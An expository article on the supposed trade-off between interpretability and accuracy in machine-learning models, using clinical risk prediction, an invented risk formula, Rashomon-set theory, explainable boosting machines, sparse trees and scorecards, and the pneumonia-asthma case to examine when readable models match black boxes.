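# Interpretability and accuracy in machine-learning models, and how post-hoc explanations are classified and used in medicine

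## Model types, and two ways to understand a prediction

Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand how a model arrives at its predictions. In machine learning, a model is a formula or procedure whose details a computer has set by fitting it to data. Some models are small or orderly enough for a person to read directly. Others contain thousands or even billions of fitted numbers. To find out why one of these gave a certain answer, researchers usually run a second procedure on it after training and call the result an explanation. Both approaches are used in medicine, where software estimates, for example, a patient's risk of dying, and a doctor has to decide whether to act on the estimate. Many people believe that readable models predict less accurately. Researchers have long disputed how far that is true and how far to trust explanations of unreadable models.

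### Predicting from past cases

Most clinical prediction models are built using supervised learning. A developer collects past cases, each with an input and a label. The input is a list of features, such as age, blood pressure and a blood test result or, for a scan, the brightness of every pixel. The label is the outcome to predict, such as whether the patient died in hospital. A training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible.

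A model could match old cases perfectly by storing them, but that would not help it with the next patient. Developers therefore hold back some cases as test data and count the model's errors on them. *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy, 2020) defines the risk of a classifier as the probability that it mislabels a new case from the same source as the training cases. The error rate on test data estimates that probability. Patients at another hospital may differ from those in the test set, so the estimate may not apply to them.

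A common measure of clinical models is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who has the condition a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* reports the AUROC of several early warning scores, which hospitals use to spot ward patients who are about to deteriorate. It was 0.834 for eCARTv5, a machine-learning score; 0.766 for NEWS, a points score that a nurse can add up by hand; and 0.704 for MEWS, an older points score.

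The AUROC measures only ranking, and a model that ranks well can still raise many false alarms. At its moderate-risk threshold, eCARTv5 flagged 51.8% of true cases, but only 9.0% of its flags were correct.

### An invented risk model

A very small model helps in comparing methods, because anyone can check it by hand:

risk of death = 0.05 + 0.10A + 0.10B + 0.20AB

A is 1 if the patient has low blood pressure and 0 if not. B is 1 if the patient has high lactate and 0 if not. Lactate builds up in the blood when tissues run short of oxygen. The risk is 0.05 for a patient with neither sign, 0.15 for a patient with only one, and 0.45 for a patient with both. These numbers are invented for illustration.

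The last term of the formula is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. Low blood pressure adds 0.10 to the risk of a patient with normal lactate but 0.30 to the risk of a patient with high lactate. So there is no single obvious answer to how much low blood pressure contributed to the risk of a patient with both signs.

Suppose a hospital has 400 patients, 100 with each combination of signs, and deaths follow the formula exactly. Then 80 die and 320 survive, which makes 25,600 pairs of one patient who died and one who survived. The formula gives the patient who died a higher risk in 14,775 pairs and gives both patients the same risk in 8,050, so its AUROC is about 0.73. The AUROC is far from 1 even though the formula gives every patient's true risk, because some patients die while others at the same risk survive. A model with outputs of 0.01,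 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03 for the four combinations would also have an AUROC of 0.73, since it ranks the patients in the same order, but its risk estimates would be much too low.

### Model types, from small to large

A point scorecard such as NEWS gives points for each of a few bedside measurements, including breathing rate and temperature, and adds them up. A person can follow it by reading one table.

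Linear regression multiplies each feature by a weight and sums the results. Logistic regression does the same and then passes the sum *s* through the curve 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)), which turns any number into a probability. To follow either model, a reader needs one weight per feature. Logistic weights take some practice to interpret because they act on the logarithm of the odds, not on the risk itself. Understanding even these models depends a good deal on the reader, and also on how the results are presented. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a large survey of the field by Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), cites a study in which people estimated outcomes correctly in 10% of cases when they saw results as probabilities and in 46% when they saw natural frequencies ("15 of every 100 patients").

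A decision tree is a branching series of questions that ends in a prediction. The invented model can be written as a tree in which the first question is whether blood pressure is low and the second is whether lactate is high, with the four risks at the ends of the branches. A reader can follow one prediction by reading only the questions along its path, but needs to read every branch to understand the whole model.

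A generalized additive model (GAM) replaces each weight of a regression with a curve. The curve for age, for example, might add almost nothing up to 60 and then more and more. A person reads one plot per feature and adds the heights. The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a GAM fitted with boosted trees, usually with a few terms for pairs of features, each read from a two-way grid. On the scale of risk, the invented model needs one of these pair terms for its 0.20AB term.

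Random forests and boosted trees combine many decision trees. A forest averages the predictions of trees grown on different samples of the data, while boosting adds trees one at a time, each fitted to the errors that remain. *Comparison of early warning scores for predicting clinical deterioration and infection* applied an earlier version of eCART, a forest of thousands of trees, to obstetric patients. It estimated the probability of death, cardiac arrest or transfer to intensive care within eight hours. A person can read any one of those trees, but to follow a prediction they would have to trace the patient through all of them and tally the results.

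A neural network passes the features through layers of simple units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the numbers from the previous layer, applies a fixed non-linear function and passes the result on. A reader trying to follow a prediction would face up to millions of weights, and intermediate numbers that nobody has named. Large pretrained models are neural networks, often with billions of weights, that developers first train on huge collections of text or images and then adapt to particular tasks. Their input may be readable, such as a discharge letter, but nobody can follow the arithmetic that turns it into an answer.

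### Reading the model, or explaining it afterwards

An interpretable model, or glass-box model, has a structure that a person can read to see how the model reaches its predictions. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, doubts that an all-purpose definition is possible, but notes that such models are usually constrained in form. For example, a developer may allow only a few features, or require that the predicted risk never falls as a certain blood value rises.

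A black-box model is too large or entangled for a person to follow, even with full access to it. Rudin also applies the term to models that a company keeps secret. Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict re-arrest. Secrecy is a separate obstacle to understanding. Publishing a model would remove it, but most readers still could not follow a large neural network if they had all its weights.

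A black-box model can still be explained post hoc, using a separate procedure that describes the trained model's behaviour. Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, distinguish two sources of error. A model can fail to capture the relationships in the data, which lowers its predictive accuracy, and an interpretation can fail to capture what the model has learned, which lowers its descriptive accuracy. Other writers call descriptive accuracy faithfulness. Constraining the model makes descriptive accuracy high but may reduce predictive accuracy when the true relationships are complex. Post-hoc explanation leaves the predictions unchanged, but its descriptive accuracy may be low.

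In the invented model, someone who reads the formula for a patient with both signs sees the whole calculation, 0.05 + 0.10 + 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.45. Someone with access only to inputs and outputs might switch A from 1 to 0, see the risk fall from 0.45 to 0.15, and conclude that low blood pressure accounts for 0.30. That is correct, but it omits that two-thirds of the effect depends on the lactate.

Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, argue for readable models on the grounds that the explanation is exact because it is the model. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, points out that post-hoc methods let people examine an opaque model without giving up its predictive performance. He adds that people are interpretable only in this post-hoc sense, since how they make a decision may be quite different from how they justify it. This is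 a fair reply to anyone who demands more of software than of a doctor, though not a reassuring one. Lipton himself warns that a method tuned to satisfy its audience can yield plausible but misleading explanations.

### Lipton's three senses of transparency

Lipton's larger complaint was that researchers called models interpretable without saying what they meant. He divided transparency, the opposite of being a black box, into three properties.

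Simulatability, the strictest standard, requires that a person be able to take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation behind the prediction in reasonable time. Lipton notes that this requirement could apply to the size of the whole model or to the work needed for one prediction, and the two differ greatly for a big decision tree.

A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. For example, one node of a tree might represent all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150. Even a simple model fails this test if earlier processing has made its features hard to interpret. Lipton also cautions against trusting parts of a model just because they look meaningful. For example, the weight that links vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weakened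 immunity.

Algorithmic transparency concerns training. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model will converge to a unique solution, even on unseen data, but there is no such guarantee for deep neural networks.

Applied to the common model types, the definitions give roughly this picture:

| Model type | Can a person simulate the whole? | Does each part have a meaning? | Does training reach a provable solution? |
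|---|---|---|---|
| Point scorecard | Yes | Yes | Depends on how its makers chose the points |
| Linear or logistic regression | With few features | If the features are meaningful | Yes, under standard conditions |
| Decision tree | If small | If the questions are plain | Only with special optimal-tree methods |
| GAM, including EBM | With few curves | Yes, curve by curve | Depends on the fitting method |
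| Forest or boosted trees | No | Single trees do, their sum does not | No |
| Neural network | Only with a handful of units | No | No |
| Large pretrained model | No | No | No |

The conditions in the upper rows matter as much as the answers. Lipton argues that linear models, rule lists and trees are not inherently interpretable, because any of them can be harder to follow than a compact neural network if it has enough features, rules or levels.

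Later writers have used Lipton's terms more loosely. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues treat the three properties as nested levels, so that every simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. They call a model algorithmically transparent if a user can understand how it gets from input to output. By their definitions, tree ensembles and multi-layer neural networks reach none of the levels. Billa and colleagues give each model one main label, calling decision trees simulatable and regression and EBMs decomposable. Lipton does not nest the properties. A linear model with ten thousand anonymous features trains predictably, but people cannot understand it.

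### The DARPA chart

Many discussions of interpretability and accuracy go back to a chart from 2016. In August of that year, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, invited bids for a programme on explainable AI. Its call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (DARPA, 2016), asserted an "inherent tension" between predictive accuracy and explainability, with deep learning as the example of accurate but opaque methods and decision trees as the example of explainable but less accurate ones. The next day, the programme's manager presented the chart to prospective bidders in slides also titled *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016). The chart plots the model types of the time by prediction accuracy and explainability, with deep learning at the accurate end, decision trees at the explainable end, and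 forests, graphical models and others between them.

The chart was a sketch, labeled "Explainability (notional)" on Gunning's slide and again called notional by Gunning and Aha in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*. Rudin objects that readers took it for more than a sketch, though it wasn't generated from data and its axes have no units. She also asks whether it would be fair to compare a decision-tree algorithm from 1984 with a deep network from 2018 and conclude that readable models are less accurate.

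Similar charts still multiplied. Herm, Heinrich and colleagues (2022), in *Stop ordering machine learning algorithms by their explainability!*, merged several of them into one typical ordering, from deep networks through ensembles, support vector machines (which separate classes with a boundary) and decision trees to linear regression. They found that nobody had checked these orderings against real data or users. In their own experiments, users' ratings of how well they could understand the models did not follow the charts' smooth curve, and the pattern changed with the complexity of the data. Such ratings measure how explainable a model seems, not whether people understood it, but they are still better evidence than the charts were based on.

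Hospital data also fit the chart only partly. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* compared six scores across 362,926 patient encounters. A version of eCART built from boosted trees did best, as the chart would suggest, but NEWS, which needs no computer, beat the other two AI scores, EDI and RI. At the high-risk threshold, the median warning time was 11 hours for eCART, 8 for NEWS and 1 for EDI. Because these were finished scores from different makers, the comparison cannot isolate the effect of model type. Researchers have to train each type on the same data to do that.

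## Why accuracy and readability can conflict, and when they do not

Readable models lose accuracy when their form leaves out something real. Suppose the developer of the invented risk model insists on a purely additive formula, with one number for low blood pressure, one for high lactate and no interaction term. If the four groups of patients count equally, the best fit by least squares is:

risk of death = 0.00 + 0.20A + 0.20B

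This formula predicts risks of 0.00, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.40, but the true risks are 0.05, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.45. Its predictions are 0.05 too low for patients with neither sign or with both, and 0.05 too high for patients with only one. Putting an interaction term back removes the error.

How much the error matters depends on the measure. The additive formula ranks the patients in the same order as the true formula, so its AUROC is still about 0.73. For yes-or-no forecasts, both formulas would predict survival for everyone, since no risk reaches 0.5, and both would be wrong about the 20% who die. The error affects only the risk estimates, where the additive formula gives a risk of zero to a group in which 5% of patients die.

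When one simple model fails, another may still work. A logistic regression with no interaction term, fitted to the same patients, predicts risks of about 0.04, 0.16, 0.16 and 0.44, each within 0.01 of the true risk for that group. Its curve steepens as the risk rises from low values, which accounts for most of the extra risk of having both signs.

In *Shaking up the dogma*, Grote and Buchholz say a trade-off is genuine only if nobody can satisfy both aims at once and the choice between them is hard, because each option is better in some respects. The invented model meets neither condition, because adding one term restores the accuracy and a person can still read the result.

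### Interactions multiply faster than features

Larger models are harder to repair in this way. With *d* yes-or-no features there are *d*(*d* − 1)/2 pairs, and 2^*d* − *d* − 1 possible interactions of any size. Ten features have 45 pairs and 1,013 interactions, and thirty have 435 pairs and more than a billion interactions. Most of these will be negligible in any given data set, but the developer does not know in advance which ones. Much of the advantage of forests and neural networks is that they can pick up interactions without anyone listing them, whereas a linear model needs a term for each. When Billa and colleagues added such terms to linear models, accuracy rose, but the number of terms grew sharply and the models became less transparent.

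People struggle with long calculations well before the numbers get that large. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) asked 1,000 people recruited online to work through a decision tree, a logistic regression and a very small neural network by hand. Each model had two to five inputs. Participants first worked out the model's answer for one case, then said what it would be after a small change to the input. The answers were yes or no, so guessing would get half of them right.

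The researchers analysed the answers of 930 participants. On the first task, 77% were right about the tree, 64% about the regression and 60% about the network. On the second, 77%, 62% and 54% were right, and the result for the network was not significantly better than guessing. Participants took longer when the calculation had more operations, and some spent over half an hour on a network. Accuracy fell clearly with the number of operations only for the trees. Participants consistently failed on the largest networks, which suggested a limit of about 100 operations. However, the study had no trees or regressions of that length, so it could not separate the effects of length and model type. The participants were also doing arithmetic on made-up data, not judging patients. Still, more than a third of them could not correctly run a logistic regression with at most five inputs, which most researchers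 would call a readable model.

### The two parts of a model's error

A readable form can also improve accuracy. Dziugaite and colleagues explain how without defining interpretability at all. They start from all the models that a developer might consider and suppose that someone has judged each one readable or not. Insisting on readability then means choosing from a subset. In both cases the developer picks the model with the fewest errors on the training data. The risk of the chosen model, meaning its error rate on new cases, has two parts:

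risk = approximation error + estimation error

The approximation error is the lowest risk that any model in the class could achieve, including unavoidable mistakes. The estimation error is the additional risk that arises because the developer, with limited data, may not pick the best model. Restricting the choice to a subset cannot lower the approximation error, because a subset cannot contain a better model than the full class does. But with fewer models to choose from, the developer is less likely to pick one that fits the training cases by luck, so the estimation error may fall.

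With *m* training cases and probability at least 1 − *δ*, the estimation error is at most a constant times √((*V* + log(1/*δ*))/*m*). Here *V* is the VC dimension of the model class, the largest number of cases that its models can label in every possible way. A subset of those models never has a higher *V* than the full class.

Which part dominates depends on the amount of data. When the training cases far outnumber *V* for the full class, the estimation error is small with or without the restriction. The restriction then lowers accuracy only if no readable model is about as good as the best unreadable one. With less data, the restriction may reduce estimation error at least as much as it increases approximation error, in which case the readable model does as well or better.

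In the invented model, if the developer has to estimate the risks from patients, the number of patients determines whether the additive formula is more accurate than the one with the interaction term. With four groups of *n* patients each, the formula with the interaction term reproduces the death rate observed in each group, because it can fit any four risks. Chance variation gives it a mean squared error of 0.1375/*n*. The additive formula estimates three numbers instead of four, which reduces the error from chance variation to 0.1031/*n*, but its built-in error adds 0.05² = 0.0025. The two formulas have equal error at about 55 patients in total, and the additive formula is more accurate with fewer patients and less accurate with more. The table gives the square root of the mean squared error, which is on the same scale as the risks.

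| Patients in total | Additive formula | Formula with interaction |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.152 | 0.166 |
| 56 | 0.099 | 0.099 |
| 400 | 0.059 | 0.037 |
| 4,000 | 0.051 | 0.012 |

The formula that is wrong by design gives the better estimates with 20 patients. With 4,000 patients, almost all its remaining error is the 0.05 that more data cannot remove.

Dziugaite and colleagues point out that when a class contains a nearly perfect model, its estimation error may shrink in proportion to *V*/*m*, which is much faster than √(*V*/*m*). If only the unrestricted class contains such a model, this faster rate can cancel the advantage of a smaller class. The limits are also worst cases, so a high *V* does not prove that a model will do badly on new patients.

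Their scheme classes each model as either readable or not, with no degrees in between. It also requires someone to decide, without looking at the training data, which models are readable, so it does not cover a developer who inspects the fitted model and then simplifies it.

### Breiman's Occam dilemma

The statistician Leo Breiman, who developed random forests, made the best-known statement of the conflict. In *Statistical Modeling* (2001), he wrote that "accuracy generally requires more complex prediction methods". He gave single decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and random forests an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction. He called the conflict the Occam dilemma, after Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations are better.

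His evidence was a comparison of forests and single trees on ten data sets. The forest always made fewer errors, but the gap varied widely. On diabetes records, the forest misclassified 24.2% of cases and the tree 25.3%. On handwritten digits the error rates were 6.2% and 17.1%, and on letters 3.4% and 12.4%. This suggests that a complex model improves accuracy little when the outcome is hard for any model to predict. A small data set on types of glass does not fit the pattern, with error rates of 22.0% and 30.4%.

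Breiman advised aiming for accuracy first and then trying to understand the model. But his biostatistician friends had told him that doctors could interpret logistic regression and would choose interpretability over accuracy if they had to pick one.

In the same article, Breiman observed that many different models often predict about equally well, which other researchers later used to argue against the dilemma. He called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of a crime. With 30 features, for example, there are about 140,000 ways to choose five for a regression, and many of the resulting formulas usually fit within 1% of the best. Removing a random 2–3% of the training data could also produce quite a different decision tree with almost the same test error. Breiman saw this as a reason not to treat a well-fitting model as a true picture of how the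 data arose.

Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, argues that the Rashomon effect removes the Occam dilemma in many cases. If many different models are about equally accurate, some of them are likely to be simple. She also thinks Breiman's idea of simplicity was too narrow. He compared complex models with linear models and with trees from CART, an algorithm he helped to publish in 1984. CART builds a tree by rules of thumb and never optimises it as a whole. Rudin counts any model that fits on a sheet of paper as simple, including generalised additive models (GAMs) and trees optimised by modern algorithms.

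Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac, had already raised a similar objection in his reply to Breiman's 2001 article. He reported that his models performed equally well on test data with anywhere from 27 to 36 features. His scorecard slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 weights. Breiman considered this an exception, while Rudin considers it the norm. Hoadley's experience shows that accurate models don't have to be opaque, but one company's results can't establish whether that is typical.

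### What the Rashomon argument assumes

The Rashomon set consists of all models in a class whose error on the training data is within a chosen tolerance of the lowest. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) gives a 1–3% drop in accuracy as a typical tolerance. A simple model in this set can therefore be less accurate than the best one by up to that margin, and a hospital would have to decide whether the difference matters.

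Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, proved that under certain conditions a large Rashomon set must contain simple models. They consider a class of complex models that includes a class of simple ones. The loss, which is the penalty for wrong predictions, must be smooth, so that models with similar outputs have similar losses. Every model in the Rashomon set must be within some distance *δ* of a simple model. The set must also be large enough to contain balls of models, each made up of all the models within distance *δ* of a central one. Each ball then contains at least one simple model, so the set has at least as many simple models as the number of non-overlapping balls that fit inside it.

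If 1% of 100,000 complex models are good, 526 simple models picked from them at random will include a good one with more than 99% probability. If only 0.1% are good, it takes 5,156. Semenova and colleagues call this example artificial because nobody picks simple models at random.

In practice, the simple models being considered may all be much less accurate than the best models. Suppose the risk of death were 0.9 for patients with exactly one of the two signs and 0.1 for everyone else. The best additive formula would predict 0.5 for every patient, which is useless, while a decision tree with two levels of questions would give the exact risks. Anyone making an argument about "simple models" therefore has to specify which kind.

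Matching a complex model closely also gets harder as the number of features grows. Semenova and colleagues quote a result for models that divide the feature space into *N* boxes and predict a constant in each, as a decision tree does. For one family of fairly smooth functions of *d* features, the guaranteed error shrinks in proportion to *N*^(−1/*d*). Halving it takes 4 times as many boxes with two features and 1,024 times as many with ten. A real tree may do better because its boxes can be fitted to the data, but a tree that closely matches a complex model may still be too big to read.

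Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that most of their conditions are hard to verify for real data. As an indirect check, they suggest training several different kinds of model and seeing whether they perform about equally well. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, did this with seven methods on a set of loan records. Test accuracies ranged only from 70% to 74%, and a readable model scored highest. The check is easy to run, and it is better evidence about a particular data set than the theorem is.

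### Noisy and low-noise tasks

An outcome is noisy if cases with identical features can turn out differently, as they do in the invented model. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) argue in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* that noise is one reason simple models often do well. Noise makes a model's measured error vary more from sample to sample, so performance on the training data becomes a poorer guide to performance on new cases. A developer who checks the model on held-out data sees this and moves to a simpler class, such as shallower trees. Good models make up a larger share of that class, so an even simpler one is more likely to be among them.

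To test the idea, the researchers took 12 data sets and flipped up to 25% of the labels at random. The number of good trees generally rose as they added noise. They also showed that cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back part of the data for checking, led to shallower trees. They acknowledge that the link between noise and the size of the Rashomon set rests mostly on experiments. A larger share of good models does not necessarily mean more of them. The share rises because the simpler class excludes more bad models than good ones.

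Noisy outcomes favour simple models mainly when data are scarce or when the effects that a simple model leaves out are small. The gap between training error and true error shrinks as the number of cases grows, and with enough data a developer can estimate even small effects on noisy outcomes. In the invented model, outcomes are noisy, but including the interaction term improves the risk estimates once there are more than about 55 patients. If the interaction were half as strong, this would take roughly four times as many patients. In medicine, data are often scarce or the omitted effects small, but some hospital databases are very large.

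Rudin limits her claim to noisy problems. She notes that the Rashomon effect may be weaker for tasks where the label is certain, such as recognising whether a photograph contains a chair. She includes computer vision and language in this group and accepts that very complex neural networks dominate both. Language is a less clear example, because many different words can follow the same opening. Large networks still predict the next word well after training on enormous amounts of text, which again suggests that the quantity of data matters as well as the noise.

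In medicine, how noisy a problem is depends more on the question than on the type of data. Experts will nearly always agree on whether a brain scan shows a large bleed, so that question has little noise. Predicting from the same scan whether the patient will be alive in a year is a noisy problem.

Accuracy and readability do not always conflict when noise is low. Rudin and colleagues cite MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits on which almost any method performs well because the classes are so far apart. However, Breiman's single tree had a 17.1% error rate on another set of handwritten digits, so not every method does well on such data. Low noise also does not always mean a small Rashomon set. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that many large networks can perform equally well with different internal mechanisms. But the alternatives may all be large networks,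 so their number does not show that a small model would do as well.

A Rashomon set is most clearly tiny when a complicated function produces the labels without noise. Rudin and colleagues observe that this happens when a simpler model is trained to imitate a black box, because the labels are then the black box's outputs. Simplicity and fit to those outputs will probably conflict, even if a simple model trained on the patients' real outcomes could have predicted those outcomes as well as the black box.

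### Finding a simple model

Even when a proof shows that a simple model exists, the developer still has to find it. Finding the best sparse tree or the best scorecard with whole-number points can be NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every case quickly.

Dziugaite and colleagues give an example in which a short formula is harder to find than a long one. The short formula is a rule that raises an alarm if any of three conditions holds, where each condition lists signs that must be present or absent, such as "low blood pressure and high lactate, or fever and confusion, or fast breathing and low oxygen". Even if a perfect rule of this form exists, no algorithm is guaranteed to find one in time that grows only polynomially with the number of signs, unless the problem classes RP and NP are the same, and most experts believe they are different.

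The task becomes easy if the developer accepts a longer rule. Any rule of the short form is equivalent to a list of checks that must all pass, where each check passes if at least one of three signs is present. The example becomes eight checks, such as "low blood pressure or fever or fast breathing". An algorithm can start with every possible check and delete those that fail for any training case that should raise an alarm. With *n* signs, each of which can be present or absent, the algorithm considers (2*n*)³ checks, or 64,000 for 20 signs. A computer can do this quickly, but the remaining list may be far too long for a person. The longer form also needs more training cases, since the theoretical requirement grows with *n*³ instead of *n*.

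These are worst cases, and results in practice are often better. Rudin and colleagues report that an optimising algorithm took 8.1 seconds to find a tree with seven end points that matched the best black-box models on the loan records. Other algorithms can list all the good sparse trees, GAMs or scorecards for most data sets of reasonable size within minutes. The older CART algorithm rarely finds a tree in the Rashomon set, so a poor result from CART is weak evidence that other trees would also do poorly. Billa and colleagues found that optimised sparse trees took up to 100 times as much computing time as ordinary ones. The extra time is usually acceptable for a model that doctors may use for years, since it only lengthens training.

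### Understanding it once found

None of these theorems involves a human reader. They measure simplicity by counting terms, branches or models, and models with equal counts can still differ in ways that may matter to a reader. *The Price of Interpretability* (Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues, 2019) defines the price of interpretability by finding the most accurate model at each level of readability, so the result depends on the measure of readability. The paper compares two trees for telling apart two species of iris. Each has three splits and misclassifies two flowers. In one, the first split already separates the species fairly well, and the others refine the result. In the other, the first split leaves many errors, and the tree makes sense only when the reader reaches the end. A measure based on size alone would rate the trees as equally readable. People plausibly find the first easier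 to follow, but establishing this would take an experiment with readers.

A further difficulty is that the models in a large Rashomon set may rely on different features. On the loan records, shuffling the values of a credit-risk score raised the boosted trees' loss by 18% but the readable additive model's loss by only 1%. Someone could correctly understand how the additive model predicts and still wrongly conclude that the credit-risk score carries little information about who will default.

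Lipton's warning about coefficients that change sign applies even to a formula with only two coefficients. Bertsimas and colleagues estimate a child's age from height and weight, both on standardised scales, and get a best fit of 2.12 × height − 0.94 × weight. Heavier children are generally older, but the coefficient for weight is negative because height and weight rise together and the formula already includes height.

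## Readable models for tabular patient data, and how accurate they are

Prediction models usually take patient data as a table, with one row per patient and one column per feature. Readable models for such tables include explainable boosting machines, small decision trees optimised as a whole, and point scorecards. In most published comparisons on tabular data, the best readable models are nearly as accurate as the best black-box models, but the exceptions are large enough that developers have to check the difference in accuracy for themselves.

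### Fitting an explainable boosting machine

Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019), in *InterpretML*, give this formula for the explainable boosting machine (EBM):

g(E[*y*]) = β₀ + Σ *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) + Σ *f*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ)

E[*y*] is the expected outcome. For a yes-or-no outcome, this is the risk. The function g converts the risk to a scale on which the terms add up, usually the logarithm of the odds. β₀ is a baseline, each *f*ⱼ is the curve for one feature, and each *f*ᵢⱼ is the grid for one pair of features.

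The curves come from boosted trees, each restricted to one feature. The algorithm fits a shallow tree for the first feature to the current errors, adds a small fraction of it to that feature's curve, and moves on to the next feature. After the last feature it starts again, and it may repeat this cycle thousands of times. Since the trees for age use only age, they add up to a single curve, which the software stores as a lookup table.

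The invented risk model can illustrate the steps, assuming the algorithm works directly on the risk and adds a tenth of each correction. With 100 patients in each group, the baseline is the average risk, 0.20. Patients with low blood pressure have an average risk of 0.30 and the others 0.10, so the corrections are +0.10 and −0.10, and the blood pressure curve moves to +0.01 and −0.01. The lactate curve does the same. In the next round the remaining corrections are 0.09 in size, so each curve moves by another 0.009. After 50 rounds both curves are within 0.001 of their final heights, +0.10 and −0.10. The predictions are then almost the same as those of the additive formula fitted by least squares.

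The small steps matter when features overlap. If two columns of the table were identical, full-sized steps would give the whole effect to the column that came first and nothing to its copy. With steps of 0.01, the size that Nori and colleagues recommend for the best results, the first column gets 50.25% of the effect and the copy gets 49.75%. The order of the features then hardly matters, but each curve shows only about half the effect, so someone who looks at just one curve will underestimate the effect.

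Standard GAMs have no pair terms. Lou, Caruana and colleagues proposed adding some in *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions* (2013), because models that allow interactions were significantly more accurate. Their algorithm fits the single-feature curves first, then looks for pairs that explain the remaining errors. In the invented model, these errors are +0.05 for patients with both signs or neither and −0.05 for patients with only one. Neither sign alone predicts them, but a grid of the two signs predicts them exactly. InterpretML's *measure_interactions* function ranks candidate pairs by interaction strength. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues used cross-validation to decide how many pairs to keep. For one data set with 46 features, they kept 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs.

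The software also repeats the training on different subsamples and averages the resulting curves (Liyanage and Thayasivam, 2025, *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability*). The spread between these curves gives a rough error bar at each point.

A reader adds up the heights for one patient on the log-odds scale, where a height of +1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7. If the patient's risk would otherwise be 10%, a height of +1 raises it to 23% and a height of −1 lowers it to 4%.

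### Fitting sparse trees and scorecards

Ordinary tree algorithms choose the best first question, then the best next one, and never go back. An optimal-tree algorithm compares whole trees and looks for the one with the lowest value of

share of cases misclassified + λ × number of leaves

The developer sets λ, the penalty for each leaf (an end point of the tree). If λ is 0.01, an extra leaf is worth including only if it corrects at least one case in 100.

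The difference shows up when no single question helps, as in the earlier case where the risk is 0.9 for patients with exactly one of the two signs and 0.1 for everyone else. A tree with no questions misclassifies half the patients, and so does a tree that asks about only one sign, so an algorithm that judges one question at a time has no reason to prefer either tree. A tree that asks about both signs misclassifies only 10%. With λ at 0.01, its score is 0.10 + 0.04 = 0.14, compared with 0.51 for the tree with no questions.

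For the original invented model, where no risk reaches 0.5, the same objective gives a useless one-leaf tree that predicts survival for everyone. A developer who wants risk estimates has to replace misclassification with another measure, such as squared error. With squared error and λ at 0.005, two three-leaf trees tie for best. One tests blood pressure first and lactate only if blood pressure is low, and the other does the reverse. A patient whose only sign is high lactate gets a risk of 10% from one tree and 15% from the other.

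Billa and colleagues tested GOSDT, an algorithm that finds provably optimal decision trees by ruling out large groups of candidates without building them. It accepts only yes-or-no features, so a developer must first divide measurements such as age into ranges. GOSDT's trees had far fewer nodes than ordinary trees with up to six levels and predicted almost as well. However, its performance depended on the balance between the two outcomes, which could be a problem for rare events such as deaths.

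A scorecard is a linear formula whose weights are small whole numbers. The logistic regression for the invented model, without an interaction term, has the score

*s* = −3.12 + 1.44A + 1.44B

Because the weights are equal, a scorecard can give one point for each sign, with a table that converts 0, 1 and 2 points into risks of 4%, 16% and 44%. If a third sign had a weight of 0.72, the three signs could get exactly 2, 2 and 1 points. Most formulas do not convert so neatly. If the third sign's weight were 1.00, it would equal 1.39 points, and rounding down to 1 would discard 28% of its effect. Developers can avoid some of this loss by searching directly for the best whole-number weights, for example between −5 and 5, so that the other weights can compensate.

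Scorecards also need measurements cut into ranges, which loses information. When Caruana and colleagues retrained their additive model using ranges that medical experts had chosen, such as ages 64–68 and 69–72, its AUROC fell by about 0.01.

### Pneumonia and asthma

The best-known argument for readable models in medicine comes from a mid-1990s project recounted by Caruana and colleagues. The researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one data set, a network had an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

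The project also tested a system that produced readable rules, one of which was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real, because doctors treated these patients as very high-risk and often sent them straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that their death rate was below average. In slides from a later talk, Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner.

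The rule correctly predicted who would die under existing care, but it was dangerous as a guide to admission because it would send home patients whose survival depended on being in hospital. The data recorded only what happened to patients under the treatment they got, so no model could learn from them what would have happened under different treatment.

The team assumed the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They could have corrected it, for example by retraining without the asthma feature, but they could not tell what else needed correcting. They chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma lowered risk, but they could see the negative weight and change it.

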